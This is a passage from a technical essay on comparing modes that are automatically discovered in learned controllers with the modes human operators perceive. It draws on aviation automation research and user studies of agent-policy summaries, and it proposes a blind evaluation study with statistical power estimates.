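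He also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the belief flip at arbitrary moments. In the repaired design, adding a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed was enough, as long as the pilot checks it before each action. Rushby also mentions Degani and Heymann, who describe an autopilot whose displays can leave the pilot unable to predict what some actions will do. Better training would not solve this, because the displays lack the necessary information.

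The method's weak point is that the mental model is a guess. Rushby accepts this because he is looking for error-prone designs, not studying a particular pilot. He suggests building plausible models from training material. People also simplify what they have learned, and Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4*, names two ways they do so, both from work by Denis Javaux. In frequential simplification, people forget rules and conditions they rarely meet. In inferential simplification, they merge similar rules into one.

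The answers from Sarter and Woods's pilots look like examples of both. Few takeoffs are aborted, so pilots rarely need to know what the autothrottle does below 64 knots. Five pilots thought that selecting another vertical mode would let them leave the approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's signals. That doesn't work, but it is the usual way to leave a mode, so they may have applied a general rule to an exception.

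Operators of learned controllers probably simplify in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot gives way to people in 99% of encounters but fails to when it is reversing. An operator who watches 50 encounters has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing the exception, and may forget it even after seeing it once. A discovered "reversing" mode would be valuable because operators are unlikely to form that category themselves.

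For a learned controller, though, the analyst has to estimate the transition rules from the clusters, so a disagreement may come from a bad cluster. Many clusters also have several successors. Always predicting the most common successor of each HalfCheetah cluster would be right about 85% of the time overall, but only 51% in cluster 5. It makes sense to list the modes where even the best guess is poor, because an operator with a perfect mental model of the clusters would still make mistakes there.

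### Marking boundaries in a recording

Event segmentation is a method from psychology in which people watch a recording and press a key whenever they think one meaningful activity has ended and another has begun. They don't need names for the activities, which helps if operators have no shared vocabulary for what the machine does. The analyst then looks for moments that many people marked.

Suppose 20 observers watch 1,000 seconds of a robot at work and each presses a key 20 times to mark boundaries in its behaviour. If the presses were random, each observer would have about a 4% chance of pressing in any given two-second window. The average window would contain 0.8 presses, and only about one window in 10,000 would contain six or more. The recording has only 500 windows, so a window with six presses is very likely to contain a boundary that people share.

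People asked to mark the smallest meaningful units will press more often than people asked to mark the largest, so the analyst should word the instructions to suit the length of mode that operators need. People also press late, after they have seen some of the new activity, so the comparison with discovered boundaries should allow for a delay. Observers mark changes in the whole scene, so many will press when a car enters a tunnel, even if its controller behaves exactly as before.

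### Predicting what the controller will do

A more demanding test is to have people predict the controller's actions in situations they haven't seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) reports such a test with 147 people. Each person studied a summary of one agent's behaviour, made three practice predictions and then predicted nine more actions. One agent chose drugs for a simulated patient, whose test results appeared as six bars, and the other moved around a grid of coloured squares.

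The researchers made two kinds of summary, one for people who assume that the agent will do what it did in similar situations and one for people who first work out the agent's goal.

| Task | Summary for judging by similarity | Summary for inferring a goal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 45% correct | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

People did better than chance but much worse than software that generalised in the way each summary was designed for. The software got at least 67% of the same questions right. People also generalised in different ways. For the drug treatment, 78% described comparing each case with similar ones. On the grid, 27% described working out a goal, 15% described judging by similarity, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Those who described a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described similarity,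 although people who can explain their method clearly may also have tried harder. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though they had been told in the instructions that it responded only to colours.

A list of discovered modes may suit one way of thinking but not another. Clusters of similar states are natural for an operator who judges by similarity, but one who thinks in terms of goals may find "heading for a blue square" more useful than five clusters of positions.

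### Confidence and ratings are poor substitutes

People's own reports of how well they understand a controller can be misleading, though they are easier to collect than test results. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed 82 people short videos of three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. Some videos contained only situations that the agent rated highly, others only those it rated poorly, and others a mixture. Viewers judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

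The choice of clips strongly affected viewers' judgements. For one agent, the researchers scored from 0 (no mismatch) to 1 how far the places where viewers thought it needed practice differed from those where it actually lost lives. The mismatch was 0.47 for viewers who saw only the highly rated situations and 0.08 for those who saw only the poorly rated ones. For another agent, it was lower for the viewers of highly rated situations, at 0.01 compared with 0.35. Viewers were about equally confident whichever video they had seen. An analyst who shows operators the most typical clips of each mode could easily mislead them without anyone noticing.

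Ratings can also miss real differences. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had 20 people answer questions about which robots in a team do which tasks, and in what order. People answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with a summary that showed how the robots' tasks fitted together, compared with 3.1 with a separate chart for each robot. They knew their scores before they rated the summaries, but they rated the better one significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. In a second study, 21 people predicted what the robots would do, and the better explanations raised both accuracy and ratings. Ratings can therefore be informative, but they can't replace questions with right and wrong answers.

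### Fifteen raters and three games

Zhang and colleagues relied entirely on ratings to evaluate whether people found the eight clusters in each of their video games meaningful. They cut recorded episodes into clips wherever the cluster changed, grouped the clips by cluster and wrote a description of what the player was doing in each group. They then paid 15 people to watch the groups of clips. Each person rated two of the three games, so every game had ten raters.

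The raters scored three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean scores and their standard errors.

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips in each cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 ± 0.15 | 4.10 ± 0.11 | 4.30 ± 0.15 |
| The clips match the description | 4.36 ± 0.16 | 4.16 ± 0.11 | 4.20 ± 0.17 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 ± 0.22 | 4.10 ± 0.18 | 4.20 ± 0.20 |

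These scores are good, and they show that raters could see what the clips in a group had in common. But the clips were already grouped and described, so the raters were judging whether the grouping was acceptable, not whether they would have made it themselves. They could recognise the feature a group shared and still have chosen to sort the clips by a different one.

The same objection applies to the FruitBot clusters, which Zhang and colleagues found depend on the player's position on the screen and relative to walls and gaps. Raters can easily confirm that a group of clips shows the player approaching a wall from the left, whether or not the player has a separate mode for that situation. Showing some raters a rival grouping, such as one based on screen position alone, would have helped. If that had also scored above 4, the scores would be little evidence for the discovered clusters in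 particular.

A description can also fit ordinary clips but give the wrong prediction in an unusual situation. In Ninja, one cluster is described as the player moving to the right edge of the scene and touching the mushroom, but Zhang and colleagues found that the cluster depends on the wall at that edge. In one episode where the wall was there but no mushroom was visible, the player went back and forth on a ledge for a long time without leaving the cluster. In Jumper, they erased the carrot from an image in the "touching the carrot" cluster, and the image stayed in that cluster because the player relies on an on-screen radar. Raters who had only seen normal clips could not have anticipated either result.

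### Thirty people and thirty traces

Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, ran a small pilot in which the correct answers were known. Hong had trained a single network to control many game characters, each with a written description of its personality and job. In the pilot, 30 people each read 30 traces, which were sequences of simple action labels, and chose which of two descriptions had produced each trace. They chose correctly in 612 of 900 cases (68%), compared with 50% for guessing.

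The average hides large differences between the traces:

| Share of people who chose correctly | Number of traces |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 15 |
| 70–79% | 2 |
| 40–69% | 8 |
| Less than 40% | 5 |

On the last five traces, most people chose the wrong description. If everyone had guessed on the 13 hardest traces, accuracy would probably have fallen below 40% on only one or two, so people probably misread at least some of the five in the same way. For operators, a shared misreading may be worse than uncertainty, because colleagues who check each other's judgement will confirm the mistake.

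Hong suggests that the traces left out too much, such as the time of day, the location and who else was nearby. That seems plausible, and operators should be tested with the information they have at work. In another respect, the test was easier than recognising discovered modes. The personalities were inputs to the network, much like planted modes, and training rewarded the network for making them recognisable in its behaviour, whereas an ordinary controller is not trained to make its modes recognisable.

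Neither Hong's participants nor Zhang's raters divided the recordings themselves. It would be more useful to compare the discovered modes with those that the controller's own operators mark without having seen the clusters.

### Four ways to disagree

One cluster may contain two modes that operators tell apart. Zhang and colleagues gave two interpretations for one of the Ninja clusters. In some clips the player walks to the place where it will jump to a higher ledge, and in others there is no higher ledge and it prepares to jump to the next ledge. If a display used one name for both, viewers would often expect the wrong jump. In a car, one label could cover slowing for a junction and slowing because a sensor has failed, although only the failure requires the driver to take over.

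Clustering can also split what an operator sees as one mode. In Ninja, a high jump belongs to one cluster while the ledge below is in sight and to another when it isn't, but most players would call both a high jump. Such a split is usually harmless, apart from cluttering the display, but it becomes dangerous if an operator's action has different effects in the two clusters. The MD-88 captain presumably thought of the whole climb to 5,000 feet as one mode, but the autopilot used two, and turning the vertical speed wheel cancelled the level-off in only one of them.

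Operators may not notice some modes. Suppose a car's controller stops responding to vehicles on its left in heavy rain. On an empty road it would drive exactly as before, so the driver would have no reason to take over until a car appeared on the left. An operator could not identify this mode from ordinary recordings, so the analyst has to find it by changing the controller's inputs. The display then has to show something new when the mode is active, because a symbol that disappears is easy to miss, as the pilots who lost the runway signal discovered.

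Operators may also perceive a mode that has no matching cluster, as when someone thinks the Mountain Car is hesitating near the top of a swing. Warehouse workers who see a robot slow down for a ramp may believe that it becomes careful around people, and step in front of it. But a missing cluster doesn't prove that the operators are wrong. The analyst may have left out the relevant measurements, or the algorithm may have merged a rare mode into a common one. The action-prediction test for discovered modes also works for the operators' labels. If a label improves predictions on new runs, the operators have noticed something the model lacked, though it may be a fact about the surroundings.

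### A good score that hides the confusion

A single agreement score can hide all four of these problems. The following case is invented. Operators watch a 1,000-second recording of a delivery drone and call 600 seconds of it "cruise" and 400 seconds "hold". A clustering of the same recording finds three modes, which overlap with the operators' modes like this:

| | Cruise (s) | Hold (s) | Total (s) |
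|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Cluster B | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Cluster C | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

To calculate a score, the analyst matches each cluster with a perceived mode. A clearly matches cruise and B hold. C could match either, so suppose the analyst counts it as cruise. The clusters and the operators then agree for 900 of the 1,000 seconds.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The clusters now label 70% of the time as cruise and 30% as hold, while the operators' figures are 60% and 40%, so unrelated labels would agree 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this in the same way that the ARI does:

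(0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78.

Many researchers would call this substantial agreement. Counting C as hold gives almost the same score, 0.80. But all the disagreement is in C, which makes up a fifth of the recording, and knowing that the drone is in C does not help predict whether operators will call it cruise or hold. Operators are most likely to be confused there, which is hard to see from kappa because A and B are so easy to label.

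The analyst should therefore keep C separate and find out what it is. It could be a third mode that operators have no name for, such as drifting slowly while looking for somewhere to land. It could also consist of transitions between cruise and hold. If the drone changes mode 20 times, each change takes 10 seconds and operators switch labels halfway through, the transitions add up to 200 seconds, split evenly between the two labels. Or the operators may disagree with each other, and the even split is an average over people who are each quite sure. Comparing the operators' individual labels within C would show whether they disagree. It would also show how closely the clusters can be expected to match the labels, since disagreement among operators limits that match.

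### Modes too short to follow

Operators can't keep track of a mode that ends before they have recognised it. Suppose an operator needs two seconds to notice a change and identify the new mode, and the time the controller stays in each mode varies as it does in a hidden Markov model. If that time averages 10 seconds, the operator knows the current mode 82% of the time. The share falls to 37% if the average is two seconds and to about 2% if it is half a second.

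The HalfCheetah clusters change about 19 times a second, and even the robot's two stride cycles are too short for an operator to follow one by one. At most, an operator might notice that the longer cycle had become more common.

The analyst can match the operators' time scale by merging clusters that regularly follow one another, then compare the merged modes with the perceived ones. The short modes should stay in the record, because a brief mode can still matter if operators know when to expect it. For example, people cannot follow a half-second emergency stop as it happens, but they can learn what triggers it and keep their distance.

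The MD-88 case shows why expecting a change can matter more than seeing it. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode. People need about twice as long to react to even a simple signal, so the captain can't have been responding to the change. A brighter indicator would have come too late, but a warning a few seconds earlier that the aircraft was about to level off might have helped.

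### A blind comparison

A fair study would keep the discovered modes hidden from the operators, and the operators' modes hidden from the analyst, until both were final. It could work as follows:

1. Find the modes in one set of runs, then label a fresh set with the same method. Save these labels before any operator watches the fresh runs.
2. Choose some of the fresh runs at random for the operators to watch. Add a separate group of failures and rare events, and report its results separately so that it doesn't distort the averages.
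3. Show operators what they would normally see at work, without the labels. Have them mark boundaries and name the modes in their own words. At random pauses, ask for the current mode and the next change. Repeat a few runs to see whether each operator gives the same answers twice.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the clusters merge names that mean the same thing, such as "waiting" and "holding".
5. Compare the operators' modes with the discovered ones, using the full table of overlaps as well as kappa. Then repeat the comparison with dummy modes, made by sliding each run's labels along by a random amount and moving any that fall off the end back to the start. The dummies keep almost the same dwell times but no longer line up with the behaviour.
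6. Recruit new operators and have them predict the controller's next action at pauses in further runs. Give one group the discovered labels, another the first operators' labels, another the dummy labels and another no labels at all.

The dummy modes in step 5 show how much agreement to expect by chance. For a very regular gait, shifting the labels in time could realign them with the next stride, so swapping labels between runs is better.

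Step 6 matters because agreement isn't always desirable. If the discovered modes are a poor match for the operators' modes but lead to better predictions, operators would probably benefit from learning them. If the operators' modes lead to better predictions, the discovered ones don't belong on the display, even if they describe the network accurately. As in the action-prediction test, the labels should be based only on what happened before each pause.

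The study would need a fair number of operators. With 24 in each group and 30 pauses per operator, each group makes 720 predictions. But some operators are better than others, so predictions by the same person are not independent. If their correlation is 0.1, the 720 predictions carry about as much information as 185 independent ones (720 / (1 + 29 × 0.1)). If about half the predictions are right, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 5 percentage points, and the study could easily miss a true difference of less than 10 points.

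Halving the number of pauses would reduce the 185 only to 150, whereas halving the number of operators would reduce it to 92. Adding operators therefore helps more than adding pauses, provided that the pauses cover a wide range of situations. The study that asked 20 people about a grid world covered too few situations, because it asked about only two squares.
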